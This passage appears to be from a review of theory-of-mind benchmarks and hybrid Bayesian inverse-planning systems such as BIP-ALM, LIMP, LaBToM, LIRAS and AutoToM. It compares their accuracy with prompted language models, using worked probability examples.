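The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of question. All results are based on both the video and the text, except GPT-4's, which are based on the text alone. The two BIP-ALM columns are for the version with LLaMA 2. The version with finetuned GPT-J scored 75.3% overall.

| Question type | Humans | GPT-4V | GPT-4 (text) | BIP-ALM | BIP-ALM, not finetuned |
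|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: about to open, object is there | 95.8 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 56.0 |
| Belief: about to open, object is not there | 96.7 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 68.0 | 46.0 |
| Belief: walked past the container | 100 | 59.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| Goal: heading for an unseen object | 90.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| Goal: question states a false belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 77.3 | 48.0 |
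| Goal: opened, then closed without taking anything | 83.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 72.0 | 29.3 |
| Goal: where the path is leading | 88.9 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 80.0 | 69.3 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

A system that ignored the person and reported what was really in the container would score 100% on the first row and 0% on the second. GPT-4V and GPT-4 both come close to that pattern. They found the object's true location in a long text and gave it as the person's belief, so GPT-4V's 94% on the first row does not reflect an understanding of belief.

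GPT-4V answered only 3 of 75 questions like Mary's correctly. Guessing would have got 37 or 38 right, so the model must have been following a rule that reliably led to the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that it assumed the goal had to be one of the things in the container the person had opened. Under that rule, Mary's visit to the first cabinet is evidence that she wants the chips, even after she closes the door. The two prompted models scored about 34% on all the goal questions, well below chance.

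With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score on the text-only version rose from 48.0% to 66.2%, close to the 71.7% of BIP-ALM with GPT-J. But much of this increase came from questions that state a false belief, where GPT-4 went from 42.7% to 100%. The correct answer to these is always the object that the stated belief doesn't mention, so the examples may have taught it a shortcut. With these examples, it got every question like Mary's wrong. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered the original score slightly, from 48.0% to 44.7%. SymbolicToM, a prompting method that picks out the sentences relevant to a character's belief, raised the original score to 63.0%, but GPT-4 again got every question like Mary's wrong.

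Reasoning models make these mistakes less consistently. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, gave the text-only version to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which scored 61.5% and 55.6% overall. The two models scored 50.2% and 47.6% on false beliefs about a container, where GPT-4 scored 12%, and 45.0% and 38.7% on questions like Mary's. They had mostly stopped giving the wrong answer systematically, but they still did no better than guessing on these questions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, have since tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on the benchmark.

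BIP-ALM had an advantage over GPT-4V in visual input. Its vision module used the simulator's labels for every object and the exact position of the person's body, while GPT-4V received eight frames from each video. This advantage can't explain the whole difference in their scores, because BIP-ALM also led GPT-4 by more than 20 points on the text-only version, which involves no vision.

### What finetuning contributes

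The text-only version also lets us compare the same language model with and without BIP-ALM. Prompted directly, GPT-J scored 50.7%, which is no better than guessing. As part of BIP-ALM, it scored 61.0% without finetuning and 71.7% with it. LLaMA 2 scored almost the same, with 50.3%, 60.5% and 70.5%. About half of the roughly 20-point gain thus comes from the explicit structure and half from finetuning. The gain from structure includes some help from GPT-4, which processes the text for BIP-ALM, whereas the small models had to process descriptions of around 1,600 tokens themselves when prompted directly.

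Finetuning helped most on questions like Mary's. With both video and text, it raised LLaMA 2's score on them from 29.3% to 72.0%, and GPT-J's from 16.0% to 56.0%. The scores before finetuning are far below chance, like GPT-4V's, which means that using Bayes' rule had moved the mistake into the likelihoods rather than removing it.

An example from the paper suggests how. Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it, and the question is whether she wants a plate or a salmon. BIP-ALM first rates opening the oven as more probable if she wants a plate, because there is one inside. But Karen couldn't know that unless she had looked inside before, and opening the oven would make just as much sense if she wanted a salmon. The prompt contains both the true state of the flat and Karen's belief, and the true state influences the language model's estimate. GPT-4 makes the same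 mistake when it answers directly. Closing the oven is then evidence against the plate, and over the two steps the odds are 1.32 to 1 for the salmon, a probability of 0.57.

Whether the answer is right depends on which of the two steps is stronger evidence. Suppose a language model favours the chips by 1.5 to 1 when Mary opens the first cabinet. If it then favours the condiment bottle by only 1.2 to 1 when she closes it, the chips are still ahead by 1.25 to 1. If it favours the bottle by 2 to 1, the bottle is ahead by 1.33 to 1. A model trained on thousands of simulated people who picked up what they were looking for as soon as they found it will treat the closed door as strong evidence for the bottle.

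Larger language models don't learn this from general training alone. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues used the same Bayesian set-up with Llama 3.1. Without finetuning, the version with 405 billion parameters scored 69.4% overall and 21.3% on questions like Mary's. The version with 8 billion parameters, about one-fiftieth the size, scored 75.7% and 62.7% after finetuning on data from the simulator.

They also found a way to combine the two without finetuning the large model:

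adjusted probability of an action ∝ large model's probability × finetuned small model's probability ÷ original small model's probability

For example, if finetuning has cut the small model's probability for an action from 0.4 to 0.1, the large model's probability for that action is also divided by four, before rescaling. The combined system scored 81.3%, and still scored around 80% when the researchers moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle or outer space, so the small model had learned something more general than what a flat contains.

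The finetuned models might still have learned the patterns of one particular planner, since the same procedure generated the people in the training and test videos. Jin and colleagues checked this with 40 more videos, in which three real people controlled the character in two new flats. On the 120 questions about these videos, BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 77.0%, practically the same as before, while GPT-4V scored 48.9%. The participants chose their own movements, but they were pursuing assigned goals in a simulator, so the videos still differ from ordinary life.

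The comparison still lacks a prompted model with the same training. Jin and colleagues finetuned one video model, Video-LLaMA 2, on their training videos, which raised its score from 40.2% to 47.5%. But they trained it to describe scenes and actions, not to predict what a person with a given goal and belief would do next.

### Two people in the flat: MuMA-ToM and LIMP

MuMA-ToM has 900 questions about 225 interactions between two people, also made in VirtualHome. Each question has three options, so guessing gives 33%. The video and the text contain different parts of the story. In the text for one question, Kevin asks where the magazine might be, and Jessica replies that she found one in the bedroom cabinet. In the video, Kevin goes to the cabinet, opens it and closes it without taking anything. The question is whether Jessica, assuming she knows what is in the cabinet, was most likely trying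 to help Kevin find the magazine, trying to stop him, or indifferent to what he wanted.

Jessica was trying to stop him. This answer depends on the assumption about what she knew, because she would have said the same thing if she had been trying to help but was mistaken. Behaviour like this depends on three things: what a person believes about the flat, whether they mean to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. Each question specifies or suggests two of these and asks about the third, with 300 questions on each. In a question about what one person thinks another wants, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. If Sarah meant to help, she must have thought David wanted it there.

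LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) represents everything in ordinary language, so it needs no finetuning or special symbols. Gemini 1.5 Pro watches the video and lists the actions, writing "grabs some object" when it can't identify the object. GPT-4o fills these gaps from the text, which raised the accuracy of the action list from 54.4% to 86.6% by Shi and colleagues' measure. GPT-4o also reconstructs the starting state from the actions. For example, if someone takes a carrot out of the fridge, it must have been there already. For each answer option, GPT-4o then writes out the implied belief, social goal and belief about the other person's goal. Finally, it scores every action and utterance of the person in question under each of these hypotheses, given what both people have done and said so far, and LIMP multiplies the scores.

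LIMP's scores aren't quite the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires. OpenAI's interface doesn't give the probability of arbitrary text under GPT-4o, so Shi and colleagues had the model judge whether each action was "likely" or "unlikely" and used the probability of "likely" as the score. True likelihoods add up to 1 over everything the person might have done, so a vague hypothesis, which allows for many different actions, has to give each of them a smaller share. With LIMP's scores, GPT-4o can rate all of those actions as likely under the vague hypothesis.

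For the human baseline, 18 participants answered 90 of the questions, with three answers to each. The results, again in per cent, were:

| Method | Belief | Social goal | Belief about other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
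| BIP-ALM with finetuned LLaMA 2 | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |
| LIMP with Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 | 23.4 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

The prompted models did worst on questions about people who hinder each other. In an example from the paper, Jessica sends Michael to the fridge for a beer. The fridge has no beer, and the question includes the assumption that she knows what is in it. Gemini classified her answer as help because she had given Michael a location when he asked for one, without checking whether the location was right. In a similar case with a carrot and a microwave, Gemini couldn't detect from the video whether Michael had found the carrot, and it again assumed good intentions.

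Poor vision explains only a small part of this. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the true list of actions, it still scored only 53.2%. LIMP scored 55.3% without the inverse planning step, so that step added about 21 points. Shi and colleagues attribute this to language models being better at working forwards than backwards. GPT-4o can easily write a lie for someone who wants to mislead Michael, and it can tell that a truthful answer would be out of character, but it is much worse at starting from the answer and deciding whether it was a lie. LIMP uses its language model only for the forward direction.

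LIMP's lead over GPT-4o, its main backend model, depends on how researchers present the material to the model. In the AutoToM paper, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single description combining the video and the text, and it scored 63.6%. That would reduce LIMP's lead from 26 points to 13.

LIMP also inherits errors from the model that processes the video. In one case, Gemini's output described Michael taking wine from a bathroom cabinet, when he had only looked inside. LIMP then inferred that the wine had been there from the start and interpreted Sarah's misleading directions as honest help.

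### Outside their own benchmarks

Both hybrids did well on the benchmarks their makers built alongside them, BIP-ALM on MMToM-QA and LIMP on MuMA-ToM. But BIP-ALM scored at chance on MuMA-ToM, even though Shi and colleagues gave it a full description of the events, which was more than LIMP received. Its hypotheses can represent which object a person wants and where they think it is, but not an intention to hinder somebody, so they can't describe what Jessica is doing when she lies about the magazine.

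In the AutoToM paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the two hybrids, using GPT-4o as the backend model for both and fused text as the input. They also included Hi-ToM, a set of text stories about where one character thinks another thinks an object is, with up to four layers of belief.

| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| BIP-ALM | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 |
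| LIMP | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 |

The two hybrids' scores on MuMA-ToM are identical to the original scores, including for every type of question, so they appear to be the old results. If so, the 33.9% is the score of BIP-ALM with finetuned LLaMA 2 and doesn't show how well BIP-ALM would do with GPT-4o. The results on MMToM-QA and Hi-ToM are new.

On MMToM-QA, replacing a finetuned model of 7 billion parameters with GPT-4o lowered BIP-ALM's score from 76.7% to 56.2%. The Bayesian structure still added 12 points to what GPT-4o achieved alone, similar to the 10 points it had added to GPT-J and LLaMA 2 before finetuning. But the GPT-4o version lacked the 20,000 examples of how people in the simulator behave. It even scored below BIP-ALM with the original GPT-J, which reached 65.3%, possibly because GPT-J is a base model whose probabilities for any action are directly available, while GPT-4o's are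 not.

LIMP's structure prevented its language model from answering some Hi-ToM questions that the model could answer on its own. These questions involve no beliefs and ask only where an object really is. GPT-4o answered 92.5% of them correctly when prompted directly, but only 5% as part of LIMP. The difficulty of nested beliefs therefore can't explain LIMP's 6.5% on Hi-ToM, and neither can finetuning, because LIMP wasn't finetuned.

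The structure of the stories in ToMi, the Sally-Anne-style benchmark, may explain why. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a character's actions in these stories change where things are but reveal nothing about what the character believes. Beliefs depend on who was in the room when somebody moved the object. Hi-ToM's stories are built in much the same way. LIMP looks for the hypothesis that makes a person's actions and words most probable, and if they are equally probable under every hypothesis, its choice depends on noise in GPT-4o's scores. LIMP also has no explicit step for updating a belief after a person has seen or missed something. BIP-ALM has such a step, but its rules are for one person looking for one object in a flat.

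The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier for the hybrids, BIP-ALM and LIMP, because they take their hypotheses from the answer options. With Mary, they only have to decide between chips and a condiment bottle, whereas a robot in her kitchen would also have to consider everything else she might be looking for. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a key limitation that researchers had tested both systems only on questions with answer options.

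## Matching human judgments about beliefs: LaBToM and LIRAS

The questions in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM have official answers. Three other hybrids, NIPE, LaBToM and LIRAS, are instead compared with people's graded judgments. Participants watch or read about someone solving a puzzle, then rate how likely each goal is or how plausible a sentence about that person's beliefs is. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the participants' average ratings. All three come from an overlapping group of researchers centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

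### From a sentence to a formula

LaBToM (Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind) rates sentences such as "The player thinks a key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2." It was developed from a simpler model by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*. Both use the gem puzzle from the CLIPS experiments, but with one player and closed boxes, each either empty or holding one key. In the 2024 version, the player knows what is in the boxes but the people watching don't.

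A language model first translates the sentence into a logical formula, which can include symbols for "not" and "or". For example, "The player believes that there is a blue key in box 1" becomes a formula meaning "the player believes that there exists a key such that the key is blue and the key is inside box 1". The program then lists every combination of a goal and a set of box contents, and uses the Boltzmann formula to weight each one by how well it explains the player's moves. The rating for the sentence is the total weight of the combinations in which the formula is true.

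In one puzzle, the player picks up a red key. Only the circular gem requires a red key, and it also requires a blue one. The player then walks past box 1, and both the model and the human participants rate a blue key there as extremely unlikely, because a player who knew of one would have stopped for it. As the player heads for box 2, the rating for a blue key in box 2 goes up. In a second puzzle, the player passes box 2 as well, and the rating for box 3 goes up instead.

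One hundred participants each rated half of the 18 scenarios, with two sentences per scenario. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.92 for the sentences and 0.93 for the goals. Ying and colleagues also tried a version in which the player moves closer to the gem at every step and never detours for a key. Its correlation on the sentences was 0.04, so a model of the player has to include planning. A rule that reports what the boxes contain, without modeling the player, had a correlation of 0.64 because this player's beliefs about the boxes are always correct. The study didn't include a prompted model.

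LaBToM allows the player to be unsure or mistaken. The player has a probability for each possible location of a key, and the formulas describe those probabilities. "More likely in box 1 than in box 2" means that the player's probability for box 1 is higher than for box 2. Other words set a minimum probability. The player thinks something "might" be true if its probability is at least 0.20, "believes" it at 0.75, and thinks it "must" be true at 0.95. The program checks each formula against the notation's grammar as the language model writes it, so it can always evaluate the result.

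### One sentence, two layers of probability

In a made-up example, a player needs a blue key that is in either box 1 or box 2. The boxes are three steps away in opposite directions, so opening the wrong one first adds six steps. The observer starts out considering it equally likely that the player gives box 1 a 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 probability of holding the key.

The player goes to box 2. We treat the choice of box as a single action and set β to 1. For a player who gives box 1 a probability of 0.9, the expected cost is 3 + 6 × 0.9 = 8.4 for trying box 2 first and 3.6 for trying box 1 first, so this player would go to box 2 with a probability of only 0.008.

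| Player's probability for box 1 | Probability of choosing box 2 | Observer's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.661 |

"The player thinks the key is more likely in box 1 than in box 2" holds only in the first row. Its rating was 0.33 before the player moved and is now 0.005. "The player believes the key is in box 2" is rated 0.66, because only the last row reaches the threshold of 0.75. "The player thinks the key might be in box 1" holds in the first two rows and is rated 0.34. "The player thinks the key must be in box 2" is rated zero, because even the most confident player here gives box 2 a probability of only 0.9.

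Suppose the player opens box 2 and finds it empty. All three possible players become certain that the key is in box 1, and the probability of the first sentence rises to 1. An observer who knew from the start that the key was in box 1 could also have said, while the player was still walking, that the player probably had a false belief.

### How much the fitted thresholds explain

The LaBToM experiment had 20 scenarios. One group of participants wrote sentences about what the player believed, and a separate group rated them. The sentences included claims about knowledge and false belief, and some used words such as "might" and "must". LaBToM's ratings followed the human ratings more closely than ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini and reduced versions of LaBToM did.

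The comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini isn't entirely even, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to human data. In the example with two boxes, lowering the threshold for "must" from 0.95 to 0.85 would raise the rating of the "must" sentence from zero to 0.66, and lowering the threshold for "might" from 0.20 to 0.05 would raise the "might" sentence from 0.34 to 1. Shifting every rating equally wouldn't affect the correlation, but changing a threshold shifts only the sentences that contain that word. Good thresholds therefore put the "might" sentences in the right place relative to the "must" sentences, whatever the player does. A prompted model has to rely on what it learned from text about how the words are used.

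The thresholds can't explain everything, though. They contain no information about which box the player walked to, so if two sentences both say "believes" but name different boxes, any difference between their ratings must come from the inference. A comparison such as "more likely in box 1 than in box 2" doesn't use a threshold. The 2024 model, whose player was never unsure, reached 0.92 without thresholds. A fairer test would fit the thresholds on some scenarios and score the model on others, or also fit a correction for each word to GPT-4o's ratings.

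### NIPE: the same idea with written scenes

The first of the three hybrids worked on text alone and inferred goals, not beliefs. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used 18 short descriptions of a game show in which a contestant, Alice, wants a gold, silver or bronze trophy. Some trophies are behind locked doors. In one description, the gold trophy is behind two doors, the silver behind one and the bronze behind none, and Alice picks up one key. Forty-six participants rated how likely each trophy was to be Alice's goal, on a scale from 1 to 7.

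GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code, with two or three solved examples in its prompt. A sentence about a door becomes a condition on the map, a sentence about keys becomes a rule of the game, and a sentence about Alice becomes an observed action. The program draws a map that satisfies the conditions, finds the shortest route to every trophy, and calculates the posterior exactly. Its prior favours nearby trophies, with each trophy's probability inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it.

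NIPE's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93. GPT-4, prompted with the instructions the participants had read, reached 0.66, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.10. NIPE uses GPT-3.5 as its backend model, so its correlation was 0.83 higher than that of the same model without NIPE. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few descriptions, but NIPE's 95% confidence interval (0.88 to 0.95) lies entirely above GPT-4's (0.40 to 0.79).

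GPT-4 did well when any key opened any door and when keys opened doors of their own colour. When a key opened only doors of a *different* colour, the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's fell to about zero, and GPT-3.5's was negative. GPT-4 agreed with people on some of these descriptions and gave nearly the opposite ratings on others, as if it had missed the rule. But once GPT-3.5 has written the unusual rule as code, the planner always applies it instead of the usual one.

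GPT-4 also had trouble with a scene that has no keys. The gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south, and Alice walks 4 steps south. People and NIPE chose bronze, since Alice has walked past the silver trophy. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose silver. NIPE's prior also favours silver over bronze, by 5 to 3, and the first three steps fit both equally well, so the choice between them depends on the fourth step. If that step is, say, eight times as probable when Alice wants bronze as when she wants silver, bronze ends up ahead by almost 5 to 1.

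GPT-4's prompt had no solved examples and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and Ying and colleagues noted that adding these might help. GPT-4's mistakes about the colour rule and the trophy Alice passed are also the kind a model can catch by writing out its reasoning. The NIPE results are therefore better evidence of what a small model gains from a planner than of what GPT-4 couldn't do.

### LIRAS: writing a new model for each scene

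In NIPE, the researchers decided in advance what sort of map and agent the code would describe. LIRAS builds in fewer such decisions and works from pictures as well as text. Its backend is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model that accepts images. It uses the same set of prompts, with a single toy example, for every kind of puzzle in the study.

Gemini first turns the instructions into rules that state when each action is possible and what it changes. It then specifies whether the agent can see everything, which goals it might have, what its actions might cost, and how rational it is. Gemini reads the pictures one grid square at a time, writing down what is in each. The program finds the action that would turn each frame into the next. If the code doesn't run, Gemini tries again.

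A planner then goes through every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief. When the agent is unsure where things are, the planner finds the shortest path in each situation the agent thinks possible and averages the paths' costs, weighted by the agent's probabilities. This is quick to compute, but it assumes all the agent's doubts will disappear after the next step. Gathering information therefore has no value in itself to the agent, so the model has to explain a detour by what the agent expects to find at the end of it.

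Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on the food-truck scenarios from the 2017 study, a set of scenarios about an astronaut, and five versions of the gem puzzle. The astronaut crosses several kinds of alien terrain on the way to a space station and can pick up care packages. Observers judge how tiring each terrain is and how much the astronaut wants each package. Four versions of the gem puzzle have one player and differ in their rules about keys, and the fifth has a player and an assistant.

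The researchers compared LIRAS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, averaging three answers from each. All three models received chain-of-thought prompts and the same pictures and text. The researchers also tested a reduced LIRAS, in which Gemini wrote the full symbolic description of the scene and then answered from it without the planner. The table gives correlations with average human ratings. "Human halves" is the correlation between the two halves of the participants, which is available only for the gem puzzles.

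| Judgment | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | LIRAS without planner | LIRAS | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 | – |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 | – |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 | – |
| Gems: one key per door | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
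| Gems: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gems: key of a different colour | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Averaged over the nine rows, LIRAS with Gemini as its backend scores 0.77, and Gemini alone scores 0.17. Without the planner, LIRAS averages 0.24, so most of the gain came from the planner. Writing the scene down in symbols helped Gemini little when it also had to do the inference. The CLIPS experiment had no such comparison for GPT-4V.

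The scores of o3 are much closer to those of LIRAS. It averages 0.63 and scores higher than LIRAS in three rows. The 95% confidence intervals of the two systems overlap in all but three rows: the beliefs and desires in the food-truck scenarios and the value of the astronaut's packages. The two systems score almost the same on four of the five gem puzzles, including the one with the rule about keys of a different colour, which GPT-4 had failed on in the NIPE experiment two years earlier.

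The exception among the gem puzzles is the version with reusable keys. In one scene, the player walks up and then turns right, away from some closer blue keys. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for the closer keys. If keys are reusable, a single blue key at the top right opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally. LIRAS's ratings shifted in the same way. But o3 rated A and B about equally when keys worked only once, and clearly favoured B when they were reusable.

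The study doesn't establish why o3 fell behind in the cases where it did. o3 had to read whole frames, while LIRAS read them square by square, and the researchers gave the symbolic description only to Gemini. Testing o3 with that description would show how much of its difficulty with the food trucks came from reading the images. The researchers also left AutoToM out of the comparison because they couldn't get the scenes into a form it could use. AutoToM accepts only text, so they asked Gemini and GPT-4o to describe the animations. For the scene with gems A and B, Gemini wrote that the player moved down one square and back up, and GPT-4o wrote that the player collected two blue keys.

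The choice of tasks somewhat favours LIRAS. Ying and colleagues chose the food-truck and astronaut scenarios partly because hand-built inverse-planning models had already matched people's judgments on them. It was still unclear whether a language model could write such a model itself, and for the food trucks it nearly could. On a slightly different number of scenarios, LIRAS did about as well as the hand-built 2017 model on beliefs, though worse on desires. But simple motion cues had also predicted people's belief judgments almost as well as the 2017 model, so LIRAS's 0.80 is less impressive than it looks next to o3's 0.52.

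Ying and colleagues describe LIRAS as roughly at the noise ceiling on the gem puzzles, since it agrees with people about as well as one half of the participants agrees with the other. The true ceiling is probably higher, because each half contained only about ten people, and an average over ten is noisier than the average over all participants used to evaluate LIRAS. If the figures in the last column are uncorrected, the usual statistical adjustment implies that a perfect model of the average person could reach about 0.92 to 0.94, well above both LIRAS and o3.

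LIRAS also depends on conditions that a kitchen wouldn't meet. The scene has to be a grid, the instructions have to list every possible action, and the text has to state facts that people take for granted, such as that nobody walks through buildings. LIRAS can't yet handle people who compete with each other, so it couldn't interpret Jessica's lie about the magazine in MuMA-ToM.

### Whether people are the right standard

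*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues that the labels in a test of human-likeness should be people's own responses, including their errors and uncertainty. In its study, people's answers to questions from common AI benchmarks often disagreed with the single "correct" label. This disagreement is a good reason to collect human ratings, but it doesn't make those ratings correct.

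In the forerunner of LaBToM, a model came closer to people's judgments by departing from Bayes' rule. Suppose that each of two boxes is equally likely to be empty, hold a red key or hold a blue key. Before the player moves, the probability of a red key in box 1 is 1/3, and the probability of a red key in at least one of the boxes is 5/9. A model that started from these probabilities correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings, while a model that started every sentence at 0.5 correlated at 0.92. The second model's probabilities can't be right, because "red key", "blue key" and "empty" would each get 0.5 for the same box, a total of 1.5. People may have been rating how strongly the player's moves supported a sentence, which is a sensible thing to rate, but they were asked how likely the sentence was to be true.

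A prompted model can also fail to match human judgments by avoiding a mistake that people make. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task on which adults who know where an object is think it more likely that a person with a false belief will look there, an error called the "curse of knowledge". GPT-5 did not make this error. It gave the location that fitted the person's belief a probability of about 100% in every condition, which would count as a mismatch if it were scored against people's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings were more erratic, at 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

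Models and people can also agree because they share a bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight language models on short stories about a character who may or may not know that an object has moved. People favoured the object's original location more when a sentence began "John thinks" than when it only described what John did, even where that location was wrong. This wording affected some models more than others, and its effect on people fell in the middle of the models' range, so patterns in text would be enough to produce this part of the human response. Whether the character knew about the move matters more, and it had a much larger effect on people than on the models, which patterns in text weren't enough to produce.

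Human judgments are the right standard for only part of what LaBToM's ratings measure, because the ratings combine the meaning of a sentence with an inference about the player. "Might" means whatever speakers use it to mean, so it is legitimate to fit the thresholds to human usage. But where the player thinks the key is doesn't depend on what observers say, so a whole group of raters can be wrong about it. A single correlation can't separate these two parts. The gem puzzles would allow a second score, for accuracy about the player's goal, since the designers know which gem the player was after. The CLIPS experiment reported both scores, and CLIPS inferred the true goal better than the human participants did.

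*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests GPT-4o without human ratings. It has the model predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions, then checks whether the answers are consistent under Bayes' rule. They were inconsistent in both tasks. GPT-4o also fell short on an easier criterion, that at least one of the mental states it inferred from an action should lead it to predict that action. LaBToM and LIRAS pass the consistency check by construction, because they use the same action probabilities in both directions. A hybrid with a poor model of the agent would also pass, so the check can reveal faults in a prompted model but can't show that a hybrid's inferences are true.

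## A general hybrid on five benchmarks: AutoToM against early reasoning models

BIP-ALM and LIMP did badly outside their makers' own benchmarks because each can represent only a fixed set of mental states. LIRAS writes its own agent model, but only for puzzles on a grid. AutoToM is a hybrid that tries to answer any question about what a person wants, believes or will do, if the scene is available as text. Zhang and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and compared it with three reasoning models from early that year.

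### How AutoToM builds its agent model

AutoToM answers a question in six steps. In the main experiments, GPT-4o does all the language work.

1. It extracts the events. GPT-4o identifies the person the question is about, copies out that person's actions in order, and works out how each action changes the scene. Each action becomes a timestep.
2. It proposes a small agent model for the last timestep. GPT-4o picks the variables it considers necessary from a list of five: the state of the world, the person's observation of it, their belief, their action and their goal. The state and the action come from the story. The observation, the belief and the goal are latent, which means that AutoToM has to infer them.
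3. It proposes a few hypotheses for each latent variable, such as "Kavya sees that the roses are damaged", and discards the very unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the conditional probabilities, for example how probable an action is given a certain belief and goal. As in LIMP, each score is the probability that GPT-4o gives to the answer "likely".
5. It multiplies the scores and sums out every latent variable except the one in the question.
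6. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds a variable or an earlier timestep and calculates again.

For a question about a belief, the full calculation in step 5 is:

P(belief | state, action) ∝ the sum, over all observations, goals and earlier beliefs, of P(observation | state) × P(belief | observation, earlier belief) × P(action | belief, goal) × P(goal) × P(earlier belief)

AutoToM can leave out some of these factors. For example, it can omit the goal if a question depends only on who was in the room when an object moved. It can also extend the belief to include another person's beliefs and goals. For a nested question, such as where Anne thinks Ben thinks the apple is, AutoToM picks one state of the world that fits Anne's belief and treats it as the world that Ben observes. It repeats this for each further layer of nesting. Using a single state per layer saves a lot of computation,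 but a mistake in an outer layer carries through to the answer.

Step 6 uses a measure that Zhang and colleagues call utility:

utility = −entropy of the answer − 0.02 × number of latent variables

Entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. It is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for two equally probable ones. AutoToM keeps a new variable only if it raises the utility, so the variable must lower the entropy by more than 0.02. If no further variable helps and the utility is still below a threshold of −0.693, AutoToM goes back one timestep and repeats the process.

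### The florist and the damaged roses

In one of the paper's examples, a florist named Kavya wants to make a bouquet of fresh roses and sees some that look fresh. "Unbeknownst to her", a monkey sneaks into the shop and nibbles the petals. Kavya then starts arranging the bouquet with the roses she saw earlier. The question is whether she believes they are fresh or damaged.

The first model contains the state, Kavya's observation and her belief. These variables don't determine whether she has noticed the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.50 and the entropy is 0.693. The penalty for the two latent variables is 0.04, which brings the utility to −0.733, just below the threshold.

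AutoToM then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the entropy falls to 0.135. The model now has three latent variables, which carry a penalty of 0.06, so the utility is −0.195 and AutoToM gives its answer.

If GPT-4o rated her action at 0.97 when she thinks the roses are fresh and 0.03 when she thinks they are damaged, the formula would produce this result. The posterior also depends on the list of goals. Suppose GPT-4o had also proposed, with a prior of 0.1, that Kavya wants to use up damaged stock. Suppose it rated her action under this goal at 0.1 if she thinks the roses are fresh and 0.9 if she thinks they are damaged. The sum over both goals would be 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.883 for fresh and 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.117 for damaged.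 The posterior for fresh would be 0.88 instead of 0.97.

The story is easier than the calculation suggests. The words "unbeknownst to her" tell a reader that Kavya doesn't know about the monkey, so a prompted model could find the answer without considering why she is using the roses.

The threshold is also low. A fifty-fifty guess with no latent variables has a utility of exactly −0.693. With three latent variables and two possible answers, AutoToM can stop as soon as one answer has a probability of about 0.67. Utility measures how certain an answer is, not whether it is correct. In a similar story, a chef, Kofi, puts peanut butter in a soup, and an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste. AutoToM wrongly assumed that Kofi had seen the tomato paste and concluded that he believed it was in the soup. A user could find the mistake because AutoToM lists the observations and goals it has inferred.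 After the user pointed out that nobody knew what Kofi had seen, AutoToM corrected its answer. This is a practical advantage of an explicit model, but the user has to notice the mistake.

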